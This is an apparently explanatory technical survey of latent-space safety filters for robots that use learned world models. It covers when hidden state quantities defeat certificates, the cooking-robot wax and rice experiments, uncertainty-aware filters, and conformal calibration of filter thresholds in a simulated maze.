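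In the paper's numerical example, k is 1, the lean counts half as much towards h, and the robot stands still at x1 = 0.5, so the barrier is always 0.5. With a = 0.8 and a starting lean of at most 0.8, the defect is 0.4 and the true safety never drops below 0.1. Lowering a weakens the spring, so the push bends the load further. At a = 0.5 the worst true safety reaches zero, and at a = 0.25 it falls towards −0.5, while the barrier remains at 0.5. As a approaches zero, the defect grows without limit.

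### A failure that no monitor can detect

We set a = −0.5, since a negative a makes any lean grow by itself. The robot stands still at x1 = 0, one metre from the line. We compare two runs.

In the first run, the load starts exactly upright and stays there, so h is always 1. In the second run, the load starts with a lean of one centimetre, which grows to 0.01 × exp(0.5t) metres after t seconds. It reaches the line after about 9.2 seconds, and by 20 seconds h is −219, if the equation holds for arbitrarily large leans.

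In both runs, the latent state and the action are zero at every moment. The latent model predicts that x1 changes at the rate u, and this prediction has zero error. The barrier stays at 1, so the filter does not intervene.

Adding a monitor doesn't help, if a monitor is any rule that raises an alarm based on the latent states and actions so far. Both runs produce the same history, so a deterministic rule gives the same answer in both, and either misses the failure in the second run or raises a false alarm in the first. A random rule would raise the alarm with equal probability in each.

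The robot also can't detect the lean by moving around. Suppose its policy chooses actions from the history of latent states and past actions. The two runs start at the same position, so the first action is the same. The position depends only on the actions, so the next latent state is also the same, and so is every later action. The push k × x1 is therefore identical in both runs and cancels out of the difference between them, so the gap between the two leans grows as 0.01 × exp(0.5t) whatever the robot does.

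No certificate therefore exists, because it would have to be a function of z that never exceeds the true safety of any reachable state. Its value at z = 0 would be a single number, but in the second run h eventually falls below any fixed number. A different barrier or a larger margin would not help. An ensemble like ActSafe's gives no warning either if its models share this encoder, because they can all predict z exactly.

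This does not contradict the theorem of Lutkus and colleagues, because the theorem does not apply here. It requires the barrier to avoid every latent state that an unsafe true state maps to, and in this case every latent state has an unsafe true state mapping to it. Nothing the filter computes while running shows that the requirement is violated.

The same failure occurs in the cartpole problem, where safety means keeping the cart on a track that extends two metres either side of the centre. Mootz and colleagues first used an encoder that keeps only the pole's angle and angular speed. Without friction, the pole's motion doesn't depend on the cart's position or speed, so the latent model can again be exact. In one simulation the cart started at rest at the centre, and in another it started 1.5 metres from the centre, moving outwards at 0.5 metres per second. The latent histories were identical,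 but the carts ran off opposite ends of the track, after 9.0 and 1.8 seconds.

*When are safety filters safe?* (2025) studies a related problem in which the filter's own corrections can drive internal parts of the state out of bounds. The leaning-load example differs because the failure happens even if the robot does nothing.

### Detectability and when a certificate exists

The impossibility proof requires a hidden coordinate that leaves no trace in the latent state, grows, and reduces safety without limit as it grows. Removing any of these properties changes the result.

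Suppose the lean slightly affects the robot's motion, so that x1 changes at the rate u + c × x2. The robot can then work out the lean by subtracting the commanded speed from its actual speed and dividing by c. If c is 0.01, an error of a millimetre per second in the measured speed becomes an error of 10 centimetres in the estimated lean. A filter with memory could use this method, but Mootz and colleagues leave open how well it works as c approaches zero.

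If the lean is undetectable but decays, accounting for it requires only a finite margin, such as the 0.3 metres in the example.

A certificate can also exist for a hidden, growing lean, provided the damage is bounded. A real load can stick out no further than its own height. If the load is 0.8 metres tall, a filter that keeps the robot at or below x1 = 0.2 keeps even a toppled load behind the line, leaving model error aside. This guarantee holds even though no monitor can detect that the load has fallen, but it stops the robot from using most of the space in front of it.

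In control theory, a system is detectable through an encoder if every part of the state that never shows up in the latent state decays on its own. Safety requires a slightly weaker property, which Mootz and colleagues call safety-detectability, because a hidden coordinate can grow freely as long as h does not depend on it. For example, if the load topples sideways, parallel to the line, the gap ahead of the robot stays the same.

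They proved two results for linear systems, assuming that h is linear apart from a constant, that the part of the state visible through the encoder stays bounded, and that the robot starts from a bounded set of states. If h is safety-detectable, the defect is finite and any properly calibrated barrier transfers to the real system with a finite margin. If h is not safety-detectable, and the robot could start from anywhere in some small region around a typical state, no continuous certificate exists. The designer can check safety-detectability with standard matrix calculations before training a policy or a barrier.

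The theorem does not cover hidden parts that neither grow nor shrink by themselves, such as the cart on its track, which keeps its speed when nothing pushes it. In such cases the designer has to examine the reachable fiber directly, as Mootz and colleagues did for the pole-only encoder.

### Training that discards unstable coordinates

A designer could avoid the pole-only encoder by choosing a better one by hand, but when the encoder is learned, ordinary training may produce something similar. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) showed that this can happen. A JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, is a world model that learns by predicting its own next latent state, without reconstructing the image. An encoder that gave every image the same latent state would make this prediction trivial, so the training loss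 includes a second term that keeps the latent states spread out.

Their proof uses a linear system whose stable coordinates evolve independently of the unstable ones. An encoder that keeps only the stable coordinates can predict them perfectly and spread them out exactly as the second term requires, so both terms reach their minimum even though the encoder discards every unstable coordinate. Toso and colleagues also proved that a controller using only the latent state can stabilize a linear system if and only if the system is detectable through the encoder.

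To fix this, they train another network to infer the robot's actions from the latent states at the start and end of a short sequence. For linear systems, if this reconstruction is perfect and the training actions are varied enough, the encoder cannot discard any direction in which the actions can move the state within the sequence. In cartpole tests with images and sensor readings, a standard linear feedback controller balanced the pole in none of ten trials with the usual training and in all ten with the new loss. Planners that search over action sequences succeeded in nine or ten of ten trials even with the usual training, so those encoders had evidently kept some of the relevant information.

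This remedy covers only what the actions can influence. In the leaning-load example, the robot's position affects the load's lean when k = 0.3, so a rich enough latent state would have to keep the lean. When k = 0, the actions never affect the lean, so the theorem does not require the encoder to keep it. The robot could not straighten the load in that case, but it could still move away or raise an alarm if the latent state included the lean.

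### Model error and fiber defect in trained encoders

Mootz and colleagues then estimated both margins for trained encoders that compress the cartpole's four state variables into two. They trained 30 encoders of each of two versions, with matching random seeds. The plain version learns to predict latent motion and to imitate an expert controller. The other version has an extra loss that requires a linear function of the latent state to give the cart's position, on which safety depends. The true safety is 1 at the centre of the track and 0 at either end.

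| | Plain | With position loss |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in reading the cart's position | 0.139 m | 0.006 m |
| Average latent-model error, e | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Average margin for model error | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Median estimated fiber defect | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Encoders with an informative bound | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

A bound is informative if the two margins add up to less than the barrier's maximum value, because the theorem could then certify safety on some part of the track. For a plain encoder, the typical margins add up to about 1, the barrier's maximum. With the position loss, they add up to about 0.38, which leaves a corridor of roughly 1.2 metres on either side of the centre, before a small correction for calibration.

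The plain encoders had lower average model error than those trained with the position loss, so selecting by model error would have favoured them. The two versions' ranges of model error overlapped heavily, but their ranges of estimated defects did not. The plain encoders gave nearly identical latent states to some pairs of states in which one cart was near the centre of the track and the other was about 1.5 metres away. Adding the position loss removed most of this confusion, and the encoders still imitated the expert equally well.

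The defect identifies the informative bounds partly because it is one of the two terms in the bound. The experiment also compares only two versions of one small encoder, and the extra loss targets the very quantity that defines safety. Even so, the experiment shows that training a more accurate latent model can leave the larger margin unchanged.

The number of encoders with an informative bound also depends on the decay rate, alpha. The table uses alpha = 4. At alpha = 1, only 3 of the 30 encoders with the position loss had an informative bound, because the margin for model error was four times as large. At alpha = 8, all 30 did. No plain encoder had an informative bound at any of the four rates tested.

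A controller can be safe even when its bound is uninformative. Of the 60 encoders, 59 kept the cart on the track in every test, including 29 of the plain ones. The exception was a plain encoder, which Mootz and colleagues left out of the count. In its failed run, the barrier was still at 0.26 when the cart reached the end of the track.

These figures are estimates from sampled runs, so they are not certificates, even for the encoders with informative bounds. The experiments were also run without a filter. More importantly, the encoders took the true state as input, and the experimenters used the true cart position both to train them and to estimate the defect. A robot that works from images usually has no record of the true state, and robots have already failed because a camera did not reveal a safety-critical quantity. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*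 (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) therefore replaces the defect with a quantity that needs only logged actions labelled safe or unsafe.

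## A cooking robot whose latent state lacks the temperature

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) gave a robot arm two kitchen tasks in which safety depends on something a colour camera misses. In the first, the arm holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and must lift it before the wax overheats, but the camera cannot measure temperature. In the second, the arm tilts an opaque bottle and must not spill any rice, but the camera cannot show whether the bottle is full or empty.

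Nobody knows how to write a barrier function for spilled rice as a formula over camera images, so the arm's safety filters had to learn from recordings which situations lead to failure.

### Finding the states that are already doomed

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) introduced the type of filter used in the wax task. The filter adds three parts to a trained world model.

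1. A failure classifier, l. People label recorded images as safe or failed, and a small network learns to give a positive number for the latent state of a safe image and a negative one for a failed image.
2. A safety value, V. This is the lowest classifier output the robot will encounter from now on if it does everything it can to stay safe.
3. A backup policy, which picks the action that leads to the highest safety value.

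Writing z' for the next latent state that the world model predicts, the safety value satisfies

V(z) = min(l(z), highest V(z') over all actions)

If V is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does. The name "reachability" refers to finding the states where this is true. Before each action, the filter predicts the next latent state and computes V there. If V is above a small threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over.

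Suppose the delivery robot needs 0.5 metres to stop and is 0.3 metres from the line. The distance to the line, l, is 0.3, but V = −0.2, because even full braking carries the robot 0.2 metres past the line. Nakamura and colleagues saw the same difference when a simulated arm knocked over two blocks. V turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier's output didn't turn negative until step 28, when they had fallen.

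Computing V exactly is infeasible in a latent space with hundreds of dimensions, so reinforcement learning approximates it using rollouts simulated by the world model. Each rollout starts from the latent state of a recorded image and runs for a few dozen steps at most. The robot doesn't have to fail during this training, but the recordings must include some failures, or the world model cannot simulate any.

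The method worked well where it had good training data. In a simulated driving task, the backup policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting states, and a version given the true state avoided it from 246. On a real robot arm lifting open bags of Skittles, a deliberately bad policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 lifts without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were a single sweet.

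The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours. It failed on two of three kinds of M&M's bags, which are stiffer and whose contents differ in weight. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognized the new bags as bags, but that the transition model had learned only how the old ones move. They claim no formal guarantee for this filter or for their smoother filters.

### The pan stays on the hotplate

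In the wax task, the limit was 72°C. Kim and colleagues trained one filter on colour images and another on colour and infrared images, using the same 180 recordings. The policy under test held the pan on the hotplate, so each filter had to lift it. Over 20 trials, the filter with infrared always lifted the pan before the wax overheated, while the colour-only filter failed to in 17.

The colour filter's backup policy left the pan where it was, and this was a bigger problem than the filter's timing. The filter stepped in at an average of about 69°C, if infrared brightness rises evenly with temperature.

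One imagined rollout suggests why. In a recording where the arm lifted the pan, the colour model predicted the changing picture well but wrongly predicted that the wax would overheat. If lifting the pan looks as dangerous as leaving it in place, the backup policy has little reason to lift it.

The mistake is easier to see in a simulated version of the task, where a vehicle heats up inside a hot zone but the colour images show burn marks only after it leaves. The colour-only backup policy learned to stop inside the zone, where the vehicle kept heating but no burn marks appeared. With infrared images, the backup policy learned to accelerate out of the zone.

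Kim and colleagues call this an estimation gap, meaning that the observations don't reveal whether the robot is violating the constraint right now.

### A spill that is visible only afterwards

The rice task has a prediction gap. The camera shows a spill clearly once it has happened, but the robot cannot reliably predict one.

The filter here was simpler. The world model predicted the outcome of the next 16 actions, a classifier estimated the probability of a spill at each predicted step, and a fixed backup plan took over if the highest probability exceeded a threshold. Kim and colleagues first switched the filter off and ran 50 trials with a full bottle and a policy trained to spill it. The colour-only model put the probability of a spill below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper made that mistake only once.

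Not knowing what is in the bottle doesn't fully explain those low probabilities. The bottle was empty in half of the training recordings, so if a given tilt spills every full bottle, a model that can't tell whether the bottle is full should predict a 50% chance of a spill. The colour model was therefore probably overconfident, although the recordings also included gentler tilts that may have spilled nothing.

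### Why 87% accuracy says little

To find such gaps before the robot burns anything, a developer could train a small classifier on the encoder's output and count how often it correctly labels an image as safe or unsafe. For colour images of the wax, the classifier was right 87% of the time.

That accuracy may not be adequate, because overheating is rare. In the wax rollouts that Kim and colleagues used for another test, about one sample in ten was unsafe. At that rate, a classifier that labels every sample safe is right about 90% of the time without using the image.

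Their alternative measures how much an image reduces uncertainty about the safety label:

score = (H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the entropy of the label Y, which measures the uncertainty about the label before seeing the image X, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The numerator is the mutual information between image and label. The score ranges from 0, when the image gives no information about safety, to 1, when it fully determines the label. If one image in ten is unsafe, H(Y) is 0.47 bits. The remaining uncertainty is then 0.37 bits for colour images with a score of 0.221 and 0.09 bits for infrared images with a score of 0.801.

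The remaining uncertainty is hard to compute exactly, so Kim and colleagues use the prediction loss of a linear classifier instead. This loss can be higher than the uncertainty but, apart from sampling error, never lower, so the score is a lower bound.

| | Wax, colour | Wax, infrared | Rice, colour | Rice, touch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.870 | 0.969 | 0.994 | 0.838 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.626 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.687 |
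| Normalized information | 0.221 | 0.801 | 0.962 | 0.221 |

Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on safe and unsafe images, so guessing scores 0.5. It also shows the weakness of the colour images, though less clearly.

The rice columns show that this diagnostic can give a useful sensor a low score. Colour images score 0.962 because they reveal a spill once rice is on the plate. The touch sensor scores only 0.221, yet adding it made spills much more predictable. A developer who chose sensors by this score alone would have kept the camera and dropped the touch sensor.

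To find prediction gaps, Kim and colleagues therefore gave each model three recorded frames, had it predict the next 16 steps, and compared the predicted safety labels with the real ones. In the rice task, overall accuracy was again uninformative, at 98.2% with colour alone and 98.5% with touch added. But on the samples where the two models disagreed, the colour model was right 25% of the time and the model with touch 75%. This comparison needs a second model with the extra sensor, so developers can't use it if they don't know what the camera is missing.

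### Two remedies and their cost in caution

Adding the missing sensor to the robot works, but it may be expensive or impractical. Kim and colleagues looked for remedies that use extra sensors only during development.

The world model for the wax task receives colour images but is trained to reconstruct both the colour and the infrared image. The filter built on this model lifted the pan in all 20 trials, so its true success rate is at least 80%, with 95% confidence.

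The new encoder's information score was 0.15, no better than before, because no training method can add temperature information that the images lack. But predictions of how actions affect safety improved. The F1 score of its rollouts, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.899 to 0.943, compared with 0.986 for the model that received infrared images.

The robot learned that lifting the pan helps, but it couldn't tell when to lift it. By the same conversion from brightness, the colour filter stepped in at about 67°C on average, with a standard deviation of about 4°C. The filter with an infrared camera stepped in at about 71°C, with a standard deviation of 1.5°C. The colour filter steps in earlier than necessary in many trials and still leaves little safety margin in others.

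For the rice, the researchers left the world model unchanged and lowered the filter's threshold. They chose the threshold by conformal calibration, which uses held-out spills to limit the probability of letting a new spill through, here to about 12%. The colour-only filter needed a threshold of 0.02, so it intervened whenever the predicted chance of a spill reached 2%. With touch, the threshold was 0.24.

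| | Colour only | Colour and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Full bottle: pours allowed, out of 50 | 7 | 7 |
| Empty bottle: pours allowed, out of 50 | 9 | 30 |

Both filters let through 14% of the spills, close to the target. But the colour filter also blocked 82% of the pours from an empty bottle, which are harmless. It treated full and empty bottles almost alike, so blocking six pours in seven at random would have done nearly as well.

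### Lost by the sensor or lost by the encoder

In both kitchen tasks, the camera never recorded the missing quantity. An encoder can also discard something that the camera did record. A second encoder can recover only the discarded information, as Mootz and colleagues point out in their November 2026 paper. If the camera never recorded the quantity, the robot needs another sensor, a longer memory or more caution. A monitor that reads only the latent state can't help in either case, as the leaning load showed.

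A low information score can mean that the images lack the information, that the encoder dropped it, or that the encoder stored it in a form that a linear classifier cannot read. Training a new network directly on the images and safety labels can help identify the cause. If the new network scores much higher, the images contain the information.

The proof by Toso and colleagues that ordinary training can discard every unstable coordinate concerns this second kind of loss. Their remedy is to infer the robot's actions from the latent states at the two ends of a sequence, which works especially well for growing quantities. Suppose one number in the state grows by 10% at every step, another shrinks by 10%, and an action adds one unit to both. Ten steps later, that unit has become 2.6 in the growing number and 0.35 in the shrinking one, so the action is easier to infer from the growing number.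 For linear systems, and under some conditions on how the actions influence the unstable part, they proved that the directions in which actions have the largest effect at the end of the sequence converge to the unstable ones as the sequence gets longer.

The guarantee that the encoder keeps everything the actions can reach is harder to use. It requires perfect reconstruction, which is possible only if the whole action sequence contains no more numbers than either the latent state or the true state. A cartpole has four state variables and one number per action, so the sequence can be at most four steps long. Toso and colleagues use the reconstruction loss as an incentive in their image experiments and don't require it to reach zero.

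The incentive seems to be enough in practice. On the cartpole, planners that search over action sequences worked with either kind of training, so the evidence there came mainly from a linear controller. A simulated two-legged walker is a stronger test, because a search-based planner also failed on it when the model was trained with the usual losses. Over ten trials, the planner moved the walker forward an average of 9.15 metres with the new loss and at most 0.66 metres with the usual ones. With the true simulator in place of a learned model, the walker covered 14.43 metres.

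### Why a lower prediction error may not help

Developers usually choose between world models by their average prediction error on held-out recordings. You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, argue that this is the wrong target for control. A planner compares many possible plans and runs the one with the lowest predicted cost. They proved that

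extra cost of the chosen plan ≤ 2 × (largest gap between predicted and true cost over all plans considered)

Suppose one route has a true cost of 2 and a predicted cost of 3.5, and another has a true cost of 5 and a predicted cost of 3.4. The planner takes the second route, whose true cost is 3 higher than the first's. The largest gap between true and predicted cost is 1.6, so the bound is 3.2.

The average error on recordings doesn't limit this gap, because the planner also evaluates plans that lead to states nobody recorded. Overestimates also matter more than underestimates, because the planner tends to choose plans that look much better than they are, while underestimating a plan only makes the robot miss an opportunity. The shortcut through the glass doors was the same problem, with the error in a collision estimate instead of a world model.

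The theorem concerns task cost, but a similar, simpler argument applies to constraints. If a plan's predicted constraint cost is within the limit, its true constraint cost can exceed the limit by at most the amount the model underestimates it. The colour-only rice model underestimated the danger for exactly the action sequences that caused spills.

You et al. tested the claim on two simulated tasks. In one, an object-pushing task, three training runs had nearly the same prediction error, between 0.0089 and 0.0103, but success rates of 84%, 78% and 92%. Across all runs, the rank correlation between prediction error and success was 0.024. A score for how accurately the model predicted the states reached by the planner had a correlation of 0.62 with success.

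The evidence is limited because each setting had only three runs, and one weak run accounts for part of the spread. Choosing models by the new score also did no better than choosing them by measured success. The safe conclusion is that among models that already predict well, a slightly lower average error is a poor reason to prefer one over another.

### What disagreement between models can catch

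When a world model predicts something far from its training data, it often produces a familiar picture instead of an obviously broken one. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car that drives into a region missing from the training data. The model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place elsewhere on the map, and a filter that relied on this prediction would have let the car continue.

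The UNISafe filter trains several networks to predict the next latent state and treats any step on which they disagree too much as a failure. The safety value then covers both known dangers and unfamiliar situations, so the backup policy steers away from both. The filter has to check the latent state and action together, because the predicted next state can look ordinary. In a test where the recordings contained no failures, UNISafe detected 95% of unsafe states, while a method that judged only how familiar the latent state looked detected 56%.

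In a simulated task where an arm pulls the middle block from a stack of three, the filters performed as follows over 1,000 starting positions.

| | Failed | Succeeded | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 41% | 58% | 1% |
| Filter without disagreement | 30% | 68% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 72% | 8% |

Seo and colleagues had no labelled examples of unfamiliar situations, so they set the disagreement threshold by conformal calibration on ordinary recordings. The resulting guarantee limits how often the filter raises a false alarm in familiar situations, but not how often it misses a real danger.

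*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) classifies such errors by whether they arise in the encoder and decoder, in the dynamics model, or over a long rollout. It predicts them from signals inside the model, without labels, and uses those predictions to decide where more training data are needed.

Networks trained on the same recordings can also agree when they are wrong. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, added a slippery patch to a simulated driving task, on which the car went 1.5 times as fast as in training. UNISafe's disagreement score was no higher on the patch than elsewhere, and the car crashed. In a more complicated task with a simulated arm, however, the filter flagged so many situations as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled.

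Cao and Bansal instead compare each predicted latent state with the one the encoder produces a moment later. If recent errors have been large, their filter considers a wider range of possible next states and acts on the lowest safety value among them. On the slippery patch, the error rose immediately and the filter steered the car away in time. When a real robot arm threw a tomato while working from images two-thirds of a second old, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best competing filter.

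This method can react only after an error happens, and Cao and Bansal claim no formal safety guarantee. The method wouldn't help much with the rice, because a full bottle and an empty one look the same until the first grains fall.

Disagreement between the networks wouldn't help there either. The recordings contained plenty of full and empty bottles, so the situation is familiar. Well-trained networks would all predict that the tilt may or may not cause a spill, and UNISafe is designed to ignore uncertainty that all its networks share, so that it doesn't react to ordinary randomness. Seo and colleagues list this as a limitation.

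Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, use the shared uncertainty that UNISafe ignores. Their filter searches for the worst next latent state that is plausible under the model's predicted distribution, and excludes states unlike anything in the recordings so that it doesn't react to impossible disasters. On a real arm, this cut the failure rate from 44% to 13%. With the opaque bottle, such a filter could account for a spill to which the model assigns a low probability. But it would find the same possible spill when the bottle was empty, and would stop the robot from pouring then too.

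## Calibrating a safety filter on any representation: a ball in a maze

Conformal calibration lets a developer control how often a safety filter accepts a hazardous action, even if the encoder has discarded something important. Kim and colleagues used it to set the threshold for pouring rice. The method works with any encoder, including a useless one, but a poor encoder makes the filter refuse more safe actions.

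### A threshold from 19 hazards

Suppose the delivery robot's filter gives each proposed action a danger score between 0 and 1, and refuses the action if the score reaches a threshold. The developer wants the filter to accept at most 10% of hazards, which are actions that would cause a collision. To choose the threshold, the developer takes 19 recorded hazards not used in training, sorts their scores, and picks the second lowest. If the three lowest scores are 0.04, 0.11 and 0.15, the threshold is 0.11.

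The robot's policy proposes a new hazard. If it comes from the same source as the other 19, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The filter accepts it only if it scores below 0.11, which puts it in one of the two lowest places. The chance of that is 2 in 20, or 10%.

With n recorded hazards and a target rate of delta, the threshold is the kth lowest score, where k is delta × (n + 1) rounded down. Because k must be at least 1, a 10% target requires at least 9 recorded hazards, a 2% target at least 49, and a 0.1% target at least 999.

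The proof uses only the ranking of the scores, so it doesn't matter what they mean. If the encoder outputs pure noise, the filter still accepts about 10% of hazards, but it also accepts only about 10% of safe actions. If the encoder gives every action the same score, the filter refuses everything, and the bound holds trivially.

### What the bound requires and what it averages over

The recorded hazards and the new one must be exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but successive moments of a single run aren't, because a robot drifting towards a wall at one step is usually still drifting at the next.

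The encoder and the scoring rule must also be fixed before anyone looks at the calibration hazards. An encoder trained on those 19 hazards might score each of them 0.9. The threshold would then be 0.9, and the filter would let through a new hazard that scored 0.6.

Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) stress in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* that the guarantee is an average over both calibration sets and new cases. Once the developer fixes a threshold, the true acceptance rate may be higher or lower than the target. With continuous scores, this rate follows a beta distribution across calibration sets. For 19 hazards and a 10% target, 95% of thresholds have a true rate between about 1% and 26%. For 598 hazards and a 2% target, the range is about 0.9% to 3.1%.

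A developer who wants to be 95% sure that the rate is at most 2% can use a stricter threshold. With 598 hazards, the threshold would be the seventh-lowest score instead of the eleventh. The two simple correction formulas in the survey are so conservative here that the filter would refuse everything, so the developer has to use the beta distribution directly.

The guarantee also averages over kinds of hazard. Suppose 90% of the robot's hazards involve furniture and 10% involve glass doors. A filter that catches every furniture hazard and accepts 20% of the glass-door hazards meets a 2% target exactly. A separate 2% guarantee for glass doors would take at least 49 recorded glass-door hazards, and someone would have to know in advance that glass doors need separate treatment.

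### The overlap

Calibration fixes the share of hazards the filter accepts, so encoders differ in how many safe actions they make it refuse. Mootz and colleagues measure this in their November 2026 paper, *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. The fiber defect, which they introduced a month earlier, requires the true state. It also cannot rank encoders if the only safety measure is a safe-or-unsafe label, because it then equals one whenever any fiber contains both safe and unsafe states.

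The new measure uses logged transitions, each labelled safe or hazardous. It groups transitions with similar latent states and actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazardous transition.

| Cell | Safe transitions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 19 |

In this example, 40 of the 100 safe transitions share a cell with a hazard, so the overlap is 40%.

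Any filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no logged hazard must refuse cells B and C, because both contain logged hazards. Those cells also contain 40 safe transitions, so the filter refuses at least 40, and exactly 40 if it accepts cell A. The same argument works for any number of cells, so the overlap is the smallest share of safe transitions that such a filter can refuse.

The measure is strict, since one hazard in cell B rules out 30 safe transitions. The overlap therefore depends on the size of the cells, ranging from 100% with a single cell to zero with a cell for every transition. It is useful only for comparing encoders on the same data with the same number of cells. It also doesn't limit how well a trained classifier can do, because a classifier can treat two transitions in one cell differently and may accept a few hazards.

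### The maze and the three encoders

Mootz and colleagues tested the measure in a simulated U-shaped maze with seven free squares. A planner steers a ball towards a goal by searching over action sequences in a world model. In each episode, a fixed block occupies one of the seven squares, chosen at random. The encoders receive the ball's position and velocity and two consecutive camera images, which are the only input that shows the block.

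Each action consists of five pushes on the ball. When the filter refuses an action, it makes the ball brake. Mootz and colleagues count an action as a hazard if the five pushes, or the braking that follows them, would bring the ball into contact with the block or a wall. Under this definition, a refusal is safe if braking would have avoided contact before the proposed action, because the refusal carries out the first part of that braking and leaves the ball able to finish it. The ball can therefore touch a wall or the block only if the filter accepts a hazard.

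The data consist of 3,000 episodes of random actions, and about 17% of the transitions are hazards. Mootz and colleagues compared three existing ways of using the safety labels:

- Train the world model without labels, and train a classifier on the planner's latent state.
- Add the error in predicting the labels to the world model's training loss, so that the planner and the filter can share a latent state shaped partly by safety.
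- Leave the planner's world model alone, and train a separate safety encoder on the labels.

They trained the same small classifier on each latent state. For calibration, they took one hazard from each of 598 held-out episodes to avoid dependence between successive steps, and set the threshold at the eleventh-lowest score. The training labels came from an earlier definition that ignored contacts during the pushes, while the calibration labels included them. This mismatch can make the classifiers worse, but the bound on accepted hazards still holds.

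### Same bound, different filters

All three filters accepted about 2% of the test hazards, as the theorem predicts.

| | Planner's latent state | World model with labels | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, with 100 groups of latent states | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Block hazards accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
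| Goals reached with the planner | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The filter on the planner's latent state accepts 15.3% of the hazards caused by the block, but it still meets the 2% target because block hazards are rare. The two acceptance rates imply that they make up at most about 12% of all hazards in the random data.

To check whether each encoder retains the block's position, Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in where the block is, with an action that is hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter on the planner's latent state made the same decision in both scenes of every pair, rejecting the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116. The filter on the safety encoder made the right decision in both scenes for 86% of pairs.

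With no filter, the planner reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 48% of all episodes ended in contact with a wall or the block. The filter on the safety encoder kept the goal rate at 72% and cut contacts to about 7%. The other two filters had fewer contacts, about 4% and 1%, mainly because they stopped the ball so often that most episodes ran out of time.

The planner runs do not quite give a clean comparison or ranking, because in them the safety encoder used a different classifier, the one trained with it. On the logged data, that classifier refuses 19% of safe actions instead of 16%. The difference in goals reached, over 109 episodes with a reachable goal, is too large for chance or the change of classifier to explain easily.

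The overlap correctly identified the safety encoder, and still did with 50 or 200 groups of latent states. It is less reliable for small differences. The world model with labels has a slightly lower overlap than the planner's latent state, but its filter refuses slightly more safe actions.

Refusals also depend on how easily a classifier can use the information. A classifier given the full true state, including the block's position, refuses 26% of safe actions, more than the one on the safety encoder. The safety encoder's advantage disappears at a loose target of 20%, where all three filters refuse about 4% of safe actions. At a target of 0.2%, the filter on the safety encoder refuses 28%, while the other two refuse 67% and 64%.

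### Why adding labels to the world model changed little

Mootz and colleagues don't explain this result, but their set-up suggests a possible reason. Block hazards make up at most about 2% of all transitions, so an encoder can predict most labels correctly from the ball's position, its speed and the fixed walls. Keeping information about the block therefore reduces the label loss only a little.

The rest of the world model's training does little to make the encoder keep information about the block. The training doesn't include image reconstruction, and a latent state without the block can be just as easy to predict. It does include action reconstruction, but Toso and colleagues' result covers only what the actions can influence, and no action moves the block. SafeDreamer's cost labels also seemed too sparse for its encoder to learn about hazards without image reconstruction.

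Sparse labels can't be the whole explanation, because the separate encoder learned to represent the block from the same labels. That encoder had no prediction loss competing with the labels, but it also used a convolutional network instead of a transformer, had 20 numbers in its latent state instead of 192, and learned to predict a braking time as well as the label.

Adding the labels moved the two scenes of a pair farther apart in the planner's latent state, from about 0.001% to 1% of the distance between unrelated hazard scenes. The figure for the safety encoder was 88%. A larger weight on the label loss might have separated the paired scenes further, but the experiment used only one weight. Training the transformer on the labels alone would show whether the architecture matters.

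The comparison uses only one maze and one kind of world model, with one training run for each of the two world-model encoders. It shows that a shared latent state can omit an obstacle despite safety labels, but not how often this happens.

### When a planner proposes the actions

The calibration hazards came from random actions. A planner heading for a goal proposes different actions, so its hazards may not be exchangeable with the calibration hazards. Mootz and colleagues leave this case to future work.

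The bound could fail if the planner tends to choose routes that pass the block. Suppose half of its hazards then involve the block. If the filter on the planner's latent state still accepts 15.3% of block hazards, it accepts at least 7.7% of all hazards, almost four times the target. The same change would barely affect the filter on the safety encoder, which accepts block hazards and wall hazards at similar rates. A good representation therefore also protects the guarantee against changes in the mix of hazards, provided that each kind of hazard still looks as it did in calibration.

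Even a valid 2% bound applies to each hazardous proposal, not to each episode. After a refusal, the ball brakes and the planner tries again. If the planner made 35 hazardous proposals in one episode, each with an independent 2% chance of acceptance, the filter would accept at least one about half the time.

Without a filter, 48% of episodes ended in contact. If each of those episodes had contained one hazardous proposal, a 2% acceptance rate would have left about 1% of episodes ending in contact. With the safety encoder, about 7% did. Several hazardous proposals per episode or an acceptance rate above 2% on the planner's own actions could explain the difference, but the contact figures don't show which occurred.

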